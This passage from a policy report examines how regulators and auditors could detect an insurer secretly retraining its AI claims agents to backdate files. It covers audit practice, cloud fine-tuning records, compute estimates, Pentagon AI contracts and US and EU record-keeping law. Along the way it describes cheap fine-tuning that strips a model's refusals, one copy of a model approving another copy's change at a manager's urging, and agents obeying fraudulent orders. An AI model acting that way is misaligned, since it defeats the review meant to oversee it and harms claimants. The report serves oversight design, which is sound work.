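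After the May incident, xAI said it would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, so that the public could see each change. It also said it would add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

Publishing the prompts gave outsiders a dated copy that xAI couldn't quietly alter, but they still couldn't confirm that Grok received only the published text. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler. xAI said that an update to other code had added outdated instructions and that the fault had lasted about 16 hours. If so, someone who checked only the main prompt could have missed the cause. For the same reason, the manifest for the insurer's agents has to cover the programs that assemble each prompt.

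Outsiders noticed the Grok changes because many people could see the answers and the new behaviour appeared where nobody had asked for it. The insurer's agents would enter false dates only for managers who wanted them, and those managers wouldn't complain. If someone bypassed the insurer's review process, its customers would probably never notice.

### Internal audit

The insurer's internal auditors could still notice an unapproved change. An internal audit department checks whether a company follows its own rules, and it should report to the board rather than to the managers it examines. *Bank AI Audits*, an unsigned trade article by the Regulatory Council, points out that an approval is out of date if it predates the latest model update. The auditors could apply this test at the start of an audit. If the last approval was in January and the weights file dates from 10 March, someone has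 released a change without approval.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) is written for companies that develop the most advanced models, but an operator can adapt its scheme. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the model's behaviour, audits of surrounding systems such as access controls and logs, and audits of governance, including who can approve a release or override a control. Results about behaviour go out of date fastest, because models and the ways to attack them keep changing. Governance audits last longer and cost less, but they offer less direct evidence about what a model will do. Gomez and colleagues consider a combination the most resilient, since one kind of audit can reveal problems that another misses.

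They see advantages in combining a chief auditor inside the company with specialists from outside. This would suit the insurer, whose auditors may understand claims but not adapters. The chief auditor could keep claimants' data within the company while the specialists ran the refusal tests.

Auditors should start with the machines rather than a random sample of the change records. They can list every time a weights file, prompt or permission actually changed, then look for the matching approval and identify any change that lacks one. If the insurer recorded 400 changes to its agents in a year and the auditors instead checked 25 at random, they would have only a 6% chance of picking the March change, and no chance if the insurer never recorded it.

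Internal auditors can uncover a fraud that their own bosses are running. At WorldCom, a US telephone company that collapsed in 2002, they exposed a fraud directed by the chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, even though the audit department answered largely to him. When Sullivan asked the department's head, Cynthia Cooper, to postpone an audit, she went ahead. Her team searched the accounting system itself and found entries, with no proper support, that had disguised billions of dollars of running costs as investments. In June 2002 the company announced that it had misstated $3.8 billion. American Banker wrongly cites WorldCom as a firm whose internal audit existed on paper but failed to challenge anyone.

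Still, the false entries had gone on for over a year, and discovering them took unusually determined auditors with access to the raw records. The insurer's auditors would need the same access to the servers that run its agents, and a way to reach the board without going through the chief claims officer.

### When the suspect writes the log

The main objection to relying on change records is that the insurer writes them, and managers willing to falsify claims may also be willing to falsify a form about software. Separation of duties, outside copies and conflicting records make falsifying the records harder, to different degrees.

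**Separation of duties** forces a dishonest manager to involve more people. In the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, 42% of people carried out fully dishonest instructions. If a false record required three people and each had an independent 42% chance of agreeing, all three would agree about 7% of the time (0.42³). The real chance could be much higher, because the manager can choose whom to ask and people find it easier to go along once a colleague has. At Able, several people took part. But each extra person is a potential witness, and the FDA learned of Ranbaxy's false data from a witness.

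This protection depends on the reviewers being people, or at least independent of one another. Many companies now use AI agents to write and review code. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, the same words from a manager may well get both to cooperate. A regulator could require a named employee to approve any change to what the model refuses and to be personally responsible for it.

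**Copies held outside the firm** stop the insurer from rewriting the record later, as with the hash-chained log described earlier. There is good evidence from share options that an outside copy with a short deadline reduces backdating. An option lets an executive buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. Many companies secretly recorded an earlier grant date, when the price had been low. Executives could often wait months to report a grant to the US authorities until August 2002, when the deadline became two business days.

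Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated or Manipulated?*, estimated the effect from share price movements around the reported dates. Among unscheduled grants at the market price, the share that companies had backdated or otherwise manipulated fell from 23% to 10%. Manipulation was more common when executives reported late. An earlier paper by the two researchers found that the suspicious price pattern disappeared for grants reported within a day.

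A similar deadline for AI changes would take little effort to meet. The insurer could send the regulator a hash of each change record within a day of release, without revealing the record itself. It could then no longer write a harmless explanation in September and date it March. It could still lie in March, but it would have to do so without knowing what evidence the examiner would later find, and it couldn't change the record afterwards.

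**Contradictions with other records** can expose a change record that was false from the start. The insurer's servers would have restarted on 10 March to load the new weights, and monitoring software might have logged the interruption. The engineers' messages, calendars and time sheets could show what they were working on. Backups might contain the training examples. To make a false record convincing, the insurer would have to alter all of these consistently, including some that belong to departments that know nothing about the scheme.

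The examiner should check where each date comes from. Git, the program that most engineers use to track changes to code, normally takes the date of a change from the engineer's computer, and the engineer can set it to any date. A date in a Git history is therefore weak evidence by itself. The time when the change reached a shared server is better evidence, particularly if another company runs the server and keeps its own log.

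## What developers, cloud companies and other suppliers can see

Other companies hold some of the records that could contradict the insurer's account. If the insurer had outside help with the retraining, a cloud company may have logged the job, a contractor may have written the training examples, and both will have sent invoices. The insurer can't rewrite these records, but it can delete some of them, and suppliers keep some of the others only briefly.

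### What a fine-tuning job leaves behind

The most useful records come from managed training services, where the customer picks a model and supplies examples, and a cloud company runs the training. AWS's *DescribeTrainingJob* lists what Amazon's cloud business stores about each job, including the start and end times, the settings, the type and number of machines, the billable time, and the locations of the training data and the finished weights. If Amazon also chooses and manages the machines, the record can name the original model and the training technique.

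For the insurer, such a record might show that a job started at 1 a.m. on 10 March, used the approved model and a folder called "claims-letters-v2", and saved an adapter to another folder. The record wouldn't contain the examples or mention backdating, but the examiner would know which two folders to demand. If the insurer had rented bare machines and run its own training program, the cloud company would only have a record of when the machines started and stopped.

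A developer's own fine-tuning service can hold more information, because customers upload their training examples to it. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that OpenAI tests each fine-tuned model in 13 categories, such as violence and advice on illegal acts, and blocks models that fail too often. OpenAI keeps the results with the fine-tuning job and saves the model versions from the last three passes through the data. An examiner with access to the account could test those versions directly. Microsoft also screens customers' training data and tests the resulting model before customers can use it.

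These checks might not stop an agent that backdates claims, because OpenAI's category for illegal acts covers advice and instructions, and the agent would only be entering a wrong date.

Fewer operators will leave this kind of record with OpenAI. OpenAI will accept no new self-serve fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will shut down with the original model on 14 January. An examiner who arrived in February might find the job record but normally couldn't query the model. Microsoft said that from April 2026 it would be the only company offering fine-tuning of GPT-4o, so Microsoft would hold the records of those jobs. Other operators may move to open-weight models, whose developers can't see what operators do with them.

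Websites that distribute models may record which account downloaded which file. Those records wouldn't help much with the insurer, which already had the approved model and didn't need another download to retrain it. They would help more if the insurer had replaced the model with one that somebody else had altered to stop it refusing requests. But many sites allow anonymous downloads, and people can pass copies on.

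Contractors are more likely to know what the training was for. If the insurer had paid an outside firm to write 200 backdated claim files, that firm would have the instructions, the drafts and employees who could testify about them. The insurer might instead have used a rented model to write the examples. OpenAI's guide suggests using a larger model's answers as training data, and notes that one of OpenAI's interfaces stores answers for 30 days by default.

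### How long the records last

The periods below come from OpenAI's data documentation, AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* and, for Google Cloud, a third-party guide by InventiveHQ.

| Record | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI fine-tuning jobs and uploaded files | Training examples, settings, test results | Until the customer deletes them |
| OpenAI abuse-monitoring logs | Prompts, answers and automated safety ratings | Normally up to 30 days; some customers can opt out |
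| AWS training job record | Times, machines, settings, file locations | Until the customer deletes it |
| AWS management log | Who made each administrative request, when and from which internet address | 90 days, unless the customer sets up longer storage |
| Google Cloud administrative log | Who changed a resource's configuration, and when | 400 days |

The examiner arrives 194 days after the March retraining. By then, AWS's standard log would no longer show the training job, because the entry would have expired in early June. Google Cloud's standard log would still show it. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform audit logging information* states that customers can't switch this log off.

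The AWS job record might still exist, because it doesn't expire on its own. But a customer can delete a finished job, and all its metadata is then lost, according to AWS's *DeleteTrainingJob*. This option appears to be fairly new. A user reported in *how to delete old sagemaker training/processing jobs*, a thread on AWS's question forum, that as of March 2024 customers couldn't delete training jobs and AWS kept them indefinitely.

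Deleting the job also creates a log entry. According to AWS, the management log covers all administrative operations on its machine-learning service. If somebody at the insurer deleted the job on 19 September, the examiner could see on 20 September who had deleted it. But the entry for a deletion on 11 March would also have expired in June.

AWS's standard log also leaves out individual requests to a model unless the customer pays to log them, and even then it hides the contents for some kinds of training session. The log would include the creation of a new model or a new address for serving one, so it could show when the insurer started using the retrained model.

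The supplier and the customer usually keep invoices for years because both need them for tax. An itemized invoice might list a training job separately, but one that gives only the month's total would be much less useful.

### Three hours on one chip

The retraining is hard to detect in a total of computing use because it takes so little computing power. For each token, a model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the weights takes about four more, so training takes at most about six operations per parameter per token. Training an adapter takes fewer because the original weights don't change.

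Suppose the insurer's 5,200 examples averaged 640 tokens each and the training went through them three times. That makes about 10 million tokens, so the training would need:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 10 million tokens = 4.2 × 10^18 operations

An H100 graphics chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so the job would take 10,500 seconds, or about three hours, on one chip. Eight chips working together would finish in 22 minutes. At $3 per chip per hour, the job would cost about $9.

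Removing refusals can cost even less. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, describes an experiment in which researchers overrode many of an OpenAI model's safeguards by training it on ten harmful examples. OpenAI charged $0.20 for the training.

Current legal thresholds are far too high to cover such a job. They are mostly meant to identify the most capable new models, which take enormous computing power to train.

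| Threshold | Operations | Multiple of the insurer's job |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines: a modified model counts as a new one | One-third of the original training, or about 2.1 × 10^24 for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 500,000 |
| EU AI Act: a model is presumed to pose systemic risk | 10^25 | 2.4 million |
| California's SB 53, and US Executive Order 14110 before its revocation | 10^26 | 24 million |

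Lowering the thresholds wouldn't solve the problem. A threshold of 10^18 training operations would catch the insurer's job, but it would also catch nearly every company that fine-tuned a model to write better letters. Ansari notes that fine-tuning an existing model is one of several ways to gain capabilities while staying under a training threshold, and that none of the regimes he reviewed bases any obligation on the computing power a model uses after training.

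A regulator could also try compute accounting, which compares an operator's computing power with the work it declares. Suppose each of the insurer's 2,000 agents handles 500,000 tokens a day. At two operations per parameter per token, that is 1.4 × 10^20 operations, or about 97 chip-hours a day at the rate used above. The training would add 3% to one day's total and 0.1% to a month's. Ordinary variation would hide it, because the number of claims changes from day to day and chips work less efficiently when they have few requests.

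Accounting for chip-hours could expose a large hidden workload. If the insurer rented 150 chip-hours a day and could explain only 97, the examiner would have good reason to ask what the other 53 were for. But the insurer might need a hidden model for only 1% of its claims, which would take about one chip-hour a day and could go unnoticed.

Cloud companies can also use software to recognize AI training from patterns in power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites a classifier that was 95% accurate across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. Even correctly detecting training wouldn't distinguish training on polite letters from training on backdated files. The method would be most useful if the insurer had promised not to train anything, because it would then have to explain any sign of training.

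An itemized job record avoids most of these problems. The job's small size (three chip-hours) doesn't matter if the record gives the time, the original model and the location of the data. The examiner could list the year's training jobs and look for a change record that matches each one, as an internal auditor would.

### Checks on customers, and their limits

Researchers have proposed giving cloud companies a formal role in monitoring AI. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for "know your customer" checks like those banks carry out. Cloud companies would verify who their large customers are, who owns them and what they want the computing power for. They would also count the chip-hours each customer used and issue warnings as the total approached a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. Heim and colleagues also propose that cloud companies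 keep records, verify customers' statements and help enforce the rules.

The US briefly had part of such a system. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the government to make cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. It also set reporting requirements for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly the peak output of 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When Ansari compared the EU, US and UK regimes in September 2026, only the EU's threshold was legally in force.

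Such checks would have done little about the insurer even if they had applied to domestic customers. The insurer would pass an identity check because it is a real company with known owners and an ordinary reason to rent graphics chips, and three chip-hours wouldn't set off a warning.

A record-keeping rule would help more. The regulator could require any service that trains models for insurers to keep a record of each job for several years and not let the customer delete it. The record would take up a few kilobytes and include the time, the user, the training method, and the hashes of the original model, the training file and the trained model. The examiner could later ask the insurer for the training file and check it against the hash, so the cloud company wouldn't have to keep or read the examples.

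There are reasonable objections to wider monitoring. It could expose claimants' medical details, and even a list of jobs can reveal what a company is developing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell AI models as well as computing power, so a customer may not want them to examine its work. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests raises greater privacy concerns than monitoring training runs, because requests show what people do with a model. Storing hashes addresses some of these objections, but the government would still gain a register of who trains models and how often.

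A customer could also split its work among several companies or use a foreign one. Its payment records and network logs might then be the only way to identify all its suppliers.

### When the developer runs the model

A developer that hosts a model knows which weights are running and can filter each request, but its contract with the operator may stop its staff from seeing what the filters find.

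OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes such a contract. For eligible customers, OpenAI doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. A system called Private Safety Processing looks for signs of misuse across related requests, but OpenAI learns only the category and severity of each alert. The customer gets the full details and can choose whether to share them.

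This protects honest customers well, but it would be a poor way to catch an insurer's managers ordering fraud. If the system flagged the backdating, the insurer would receive the details and OpenAI would receive little more than a label. OpenAI could act against the account, but the published description doesn't provide for telling a regulator. An insurance regulator that wanted such warnings would have to get them written into law or the insurer's contract, or formally demand the records afterwards.

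Zero retention isn't available for OpenAI's fine-tuning jobs, and OpenAI treats usage statistics and billing information as its own operating data rather than the customer's content. So OpenAI might be able to confirm that a job took place, even though it couldn't show what the agents wrote afterwards.

### The Pentagon's agreements with OpenAI and Google

The most closely watched arrangements of this kind are with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply models for the department's classified networks. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI says the contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

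OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company can "independently verify" that the department respects these limits, because the models run only in the cloud and OpenAI operates the safeguards. OpenAI can run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests by type, and some of its engineers and safety researchers have security clearance. The company also says it isn't supplying models without safety training.

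If this description is accurate, the department can't retrain or replace the model without OpenAI's involvement. That is a much stronger arrangement than the insurer's. But classifiers can check only the information available to them. If an official asks the model to compare two lists of names, OpenAI might not know where the names came from or what authority the official had, so it couldn't tell whether the request was part of unlawful surveillance or an ordinary background check.

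The published text is also unclear about what would happen if OpenAI found a violation. OpenAI says it could end the contract, but doesn't mention informing Congress, a court or an inspector general. Its cleared staff couldn't simply publish classified evidence. The company would also have commercial reasons to keep quiet. When Anthropic refused to sign a similar agreement without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, the department responded by designating it a supply-chain risk. A federal judge overturned the designation in August.

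Google's April agreement appears to give the developer less control. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* cites a report by The Information that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who reads the contract as requiring Google to remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal, says Google also accepts that it can't veto particular uses.

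Bullock cautions that OpenAI published only part of its contract, so other clauses might weaken its assurances. The difference between the two companies may also predate these agreements. Semafor's *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* reported that Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from the models they supplied to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, while OpenAI supplied the same ChatGPT it offered civilians.

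Google's arrangement could still produce useful evidence, because if the government has to ask Google to change a filter, Google should have a dated request showing which filter and who asked. An insurer that changes its own filters leaves no such record with anyone else. But Google might not know what the department did after Google relaxed a safeguard. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff worry about uses of their models that they can't see or verify.

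### A request for fewer refusals

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (The Intercept, September 2026) describes a contract document, version P00003, that the news outlet obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. The document lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI was to deliver to the department, and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

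OpenAI says it rejected this wording. Its spokesperson says the document was an early draft by the department and that the final contract doesn't include the clause. The department says none of its active contracts with OpenAI contain the phrase.

Some evidence supports the other side. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the government didn't mark any of the documents as a draft. A separate document that both parties signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version of P00003. A government lawyer confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one, then withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said it wasn't the final version and promised to send the correct one, but didn't give a date.

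The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, but it published the competing accounts, and OpenAI's explanation confirms that the department proposed the clause. It is less clear what OpenAI agreed to instead, because the government has redacted all the text under the same heading about refining "Mission Models" in the contract of 27 February.

The government also redacted that contract's "System Oversight" section, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), so outsiders can't check how much OpenAI is able to verify. The documents released so far on Google's and xAI's agreements contain no such section, but the government had not yet released their contracts for classified networks.

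If a developer supplied a model with minimal refusals and the customer declared it as the approved version, every hash would match and every attestation would be valid, because nobody had tampered with anything. The developer's records would show what it had built, but the developer might not want to reveal a change it had taken part in. This is a reason for someone outside both organizations to test how the approved version behaves, as O'Keefe's proposal for congressional approval would allow.

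The table compares what the developer would probably know in each arrangement, and whom it would tell.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | Whom it would tell |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's commercial service with zero retention | Which model runs; the category and severity of alerts | The customer |
| OpenAI's Pentagon agreement | Which model runs; what its classifiers and cleared staff detect | Presumably the department; OpenAI has named no outside body |
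| Google's Pentagon agreement | Reportedly, requests to change its safety settings; how much else is unclear | Unknown |
| Open-weight model on the operator's machines | Nothing | Nobody |

A developer may also know little about how a military customer uses its model. The Intercept reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News he didn't know whether the company's tools had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren.

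### When the operator owns the machines

If the insurer trained the model on its own computers, no cloud company would have a job record, a management log or an invoice for the three chip-hours. The company that sold the chips would know how many the insurer had bought, but not how the insurer used them on 10 March.

Electricity records wouldn't help either. Three hours on an H100 use about two kilowatt-hours, roughly as much as one tumble dryer load. In Ansari's example, training BLOOM, an older large language model, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. A utility company might notice that much, but it couldn't easily distinguish AI training from other heavy computing.

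Researchers have proposed building meters into the chips to count their operations. Ansari reports an estimate that this would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Even then, a meter that reported only totals would have the same weakness as compute accounting, because the training would be a small part of an ordinary day's computing.

The insurer could train an adapter without using its main servers. Compressed to 35 gigabytes, the model would fit on a single H100 with enough memory left for the training, so one engineer with a suitable workstation could do it. The finished adapter would be about 400 megabytes, and the engineer could carry it on a USB drive.

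The remaining outside evidence would come from the insurer's other suppliers. A backup company might hold a copy of the adapter or the training files from March, and a contractor that maintained the servers might have logged the restart on 10 March. The examiner could start looking for these suppliers in the insurer's payments from January to March. An insurer that used only its own staff and kept no outside backups might leave no records with suppliers.

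## Legal duties to keep evidence, and penalties for destroying it

An insurer that used only its own staff and machines in March would hold nearly all the evidence itself. It could usually delete that evidence lawfully until it had reason to expect a lawsuit or investigation. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping records, but they mostly cover documents, messages and logs rather than models.

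### What could survive the retraining

| Evidence from March | Who holds it | How long it normally lasts | Laws that set a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved weights | The insurer, the developer and anyone who downloaded them | Indefinitely, for a popular open-weight model | None that names weights |
| Retrained weights or adapter | The insurer, perhaps a cloud or backup company | Until somebody deletes or overwrites them | None that names weights |
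| Training examples | The insurer, any contractor or training service it used | Until somebody deletes them | No general rule; EU documentation must describe the data |
| Record of the training job | The insurer or its cloud company | Until the customer deletes it; 90 or 400 days for standard cloud logs | No general rule |
| Change record | The insurer | Depends on company policy | EU: ten years, if it is part of a high-risk system's documentation |
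| Agents' prompts and answers | The insurer; the developer, if it hosts the model | Up to 30 days in OpenAI's standard logs; company policy elsewhere | EU: six months for high-risk systems' logs; US brokers: three years for business messages |
| Staff messages | The insurer and its email or chat supplier | Often months or years, sometimes only a day | US brokers: three years |
| Backups | The insurer or a backup company | Often weeks for daily copies, longer for monthly ones | No general rule |

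The retrained weights are the most useful item, because an examiner can test them and compare them with the approved ones. They are also easy to lose. The insurer may have overwritten them when it restored the approved file on 19 September. A monthly backup from the end of March might still contain them, but a company could reasonably leave a model out of its backups if it can download the original again.

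### Six months and ten years in the EU

The EU AI Act sets two minimum periods for keeping records of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help employers choose staff or banks decide on loans. Both appear in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically in logs throughout its life, including events that help to identify a substantial modification. The provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it, must each keep the logs they control. They must keep them for as long as suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless another law, such as one on data protection, sets a different rule. The Act doesn't explicitly require these logs to contain every prompt and answer,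 so a company might comply with a list of times and file numbers.

The ten-year period applies to technical documentation, which only the provider has to keep. The documentation explains how the provider built and tested the system and what it later changed. It doesn't have to include the weights or the training examples.

An insurer that simply used another company's high-risk system would be a deployer and would have to keep only the logs. If it substantially modified the system, it would become the provider under the Act and would also have to write and keep the documentation. Retraining agents to obey unlawful orders would probably count as a substantial modification, since the original assessment would not have accounted for it.

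Neither period applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The insurer's agents might be exempt even after 2027, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims handling. The Act requires financial institutions to keep logs from high-risk systems under the record-keeping rules of financial law, which may set a different retention period.

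Suppose the six-month rule did apply, and the insurer deleted each log entry after exactly six months. The entry for 10 March would be deleted on 10 September, ten days before the examiner arrived. The examiner would still have the logs from 20 March onwards, which might show plenty of backdating. But the agents had already changed by then, so the examiner could not compare these logs with any from before the change. If the insurer had used the retrained model for only one week, all of that week's logs would be gone.

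A regulator can prevent this by acting early. The 2026 amendments let the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces parts of the Act, order companies under its direct supervision to keep any data and documents it needs to assess compliance. It can fine companies that ignore the order. The AI Office has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine, but the minimum retention period for logs is six months. Without an early order, most of the logs could be gone before it opens a case.

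### Claims files, brokers' messages and government records

Older rules about ordinary business records might help the examiner more. California's claims regulations require insurers to keep each claim file for the current year and the previous four. The file must contain the documents, notes and work papers needed to reconstruct what happened and when, including the dates the insurer received, processed and sent each document. An insurer that backdated a letter would break this rule whether a clerk or an AI agent typed the date. The regulations don't mention AI, but a manager's order to an AI agent about a particular claim looks very much like a note that belongs in the file.

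Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is stricter. It requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves, to keep many trading records for six years and business communications, including internal ones, for three. They must either store electronic records in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep an audit trail that shows who changed or deleted what and when, and allows the original to be recreated.

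The SEC enforces this rule even when nobody knows what the missing records contained. Since 2021 it has fined firms more than $2 billion in total, largely for failing to keep business messages that their staff sent on WhatsApp and other personal messaging services.

If a similar rule covered the insurer, the company would still be required in September to have the February message requesting the retraining, the managers' orders to backdate files, and probably the agents' replies. But Rule 17a-4 doesn't mention weights or training examples, and text that software assembles for a model might not count as a communication.

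US federal agencies have a broader duty under the Federal Records Act, which bars them from destroying records of their decisions and activities without authorization from the National Archives. The Act covers recorded information in any form, so an agency that replaced the model behind its AI workforce might have to keep the old weights as evidence of how it made decisions. However, the Act doesn't mention weights, and an agency could argue that they are just software.

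None of these laws explicitly requires an operator to keep model weights it has replaced. A regulator could close this gap by requiring operators to keep each model version for as long as they must keep the file of any customer's case it handled.

### When a US company has to stop deleting

In US federal courts, a company must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, which may be well before anyone sues. *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* (2003), an influential employment case, held that a company in that position must suspend routine deletion and issue a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to keep anything relevant.

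The insurer and a claimant could disagree about when the duty began. A lawyer's letter in May accusing the insurer of backdating a claim would start it, at least for evidence about that claim. Notice of the examination might also start it, if the insurer could see that a lawsuit was likely to follow. The regulator's covert test on 22 April would not, because the insurer didn't know about it. But if managers had discussed in March what to do if a claimant sued over a false date, they could hardly deny that they expected a lawsuit.

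A regulator that became suspicious in April could send the insurer a letter listing the weights, adapters, training files and logs it had to keep. This would remove any doubt about when the duty to keep them began, but it would also reveal the investigation. Guilty staff may then destroy files, as some Volkswagen employees did when they learned that a legal hold was coming.

The regulator could therefore approach the insurer's suppliers first. Under the Stored Communications Act, a US government agency can require an email or cloud company to preserve existing records for 90 days while the agency seeks a court order or other legal demand. The agency can renew the request once, for another 90 days. A request on 1 April would have stopped a cloud company's log of the March training job from expiring in June.

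### What a court can do about missing files

Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in Exterro's *FRCP & E-Discovery*, applies to electronic evidence that a company should have preserved, lost by failing to take reasonable steps, and can't restore or replace.

If the loss harmed the other side, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary" to cure the harm, such as letting a claimant tell the jury about the missing files. The court can go further only if the company intended to deprive the other side of the information. It can then presume that the information was unfavourable to the company, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the company.

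Before December 2015, federal courts in some regions could impose such a presumption for negligence alone, according to the Judicature article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). The drafters' note, reproduced by the e-Discovery Team, says that companies were spending too much on preservation because they feared severe sanctions. Requiring intent also makes sense as a matter of evidence, because people who destroy a file to keep it out of court probably think it would hurt them, while a file lost through carelessness could have helped either side.

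The table applies the rule to a claimant's federal lawsuit against the insurer.

| What happened to the retrained weights | Likely result under Rule 37(e) |
|---|---|
| The insurer overwrote them in June, before it had any reason to expect a lawsuit | No sanction |
| The claimant sued on 1 September, and an automatic clean-up deleted them on 5 September because nobody had switched it off | Measures to cure the harm |
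| After the claimant sued, an executive had them overwritten to keep them out of court | A presumption against the insurer, or defeat in the case |
| The executive did the same, but a backup company still had a copy | Probably no sanction under this rule, because the evidence survives |

The insurer might also argue that it could replace the lost weights by repeating the training. That argument would be more convincing if the rebuilt model's hash matched the one in the insurer's change record.

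Intent to destroy evidence is hard to prove when a company can blame routine deletion, but a court can infer it from how the company set up its systems. In a lawsuit that the games company Epic brought against Google, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had let employees decide whether to keep internal chats that were otherwise deleted after 24 hours. The judge concluded that Google had intended to keep evidence out of the case, and told the jury it could assume the missing chats would have been unfavourable to Google. The jury decided against Google.

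### Destroying records as a crime

An executive who had someone overwrite the weights might also face prosecution. 18 U.S.C. 1519 makes it a crime to destroy, hide or falsify a record in order to obstruct a federal investigation or any other matter within a federal agency's authority. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. Congress passed the law in 2002, after the accounting firm Arthur Andersen shredded documents about its client Enron.

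This statute differs from Rule 37(e) in several ways. It can apply before an investigation begins, if the person acts in anticipation of one. It covers false entries as well as deletions, so inventing a change record could also be a crime. A surviving backup is no defence, and individual employees can go to prison. But prosecutors must prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, a higher standard than a claimant faces in a civil case.

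The statute covers tangible objects as well as records, which matters because a model file may not count as a record. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), a fisherman had been convicted under this law for having undersized fish thrown overboard. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because a tangible object has to be one used to record or preserve information. A disk that holds a model's weights would probably qualify.

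For the insurer, the bigger uncertainty is whether any federal agency is involved. US states regulate most insurance, so hiding files from a state examiner might not violate this law, though it could violate a state law. The federal law would be easier to apply if the agents processed claims for Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, or if the executive expected a federal fraud investigation. It would apply most clearly if the operator were a federal agency and an official deleted a model to obstruct the agency's inspector general.

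### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The best-known order to preserve AI records comes from a copyright case. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, and other publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers wanted users' ChatGPT conversations because the conversations might show the model reproducing their articles. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days of the user deleting it.

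In January 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang declined to make OpenAI keep everything, but asked whether it could separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI still hadn't said it would do so without a court order, and the publishers had argued that it was deleting a significant number of conversations. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all the output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even when a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it.

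In June, OpenAI objected in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025) that the order threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that no evidence justified it. District Judge Sidney Stein let the order stand. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were infringing copyright.

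According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It excluded the Enterprise and Edu versions, and business customers with zero data retention. OpenAI stored the logs separately and let only a small legal and security team see them.

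The order lasted about four and a half months. *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* explains that the two sides negotiated an agreement to end it, which the court approved in October. OpenAI could resume normal deletion from 26 September 2025 but had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving data from certain accounts.

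The order came almost 17 months after the Times sued, too late to save anything OpenAI had already erased. It also didn't affect zero-retention customers, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve. If the insurer's agents had run on such a service, a similar order would have preserved none of their prompts. But an ordinary business customer might have had months of its agents' conversations kept because of an unrelated lawsuit.

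The two sides kept arguing about the logs. OpenAI agreed to provide a sample of 20 million conversations, and in March 2026 Wang ordered it to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The additional logs dated from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text.

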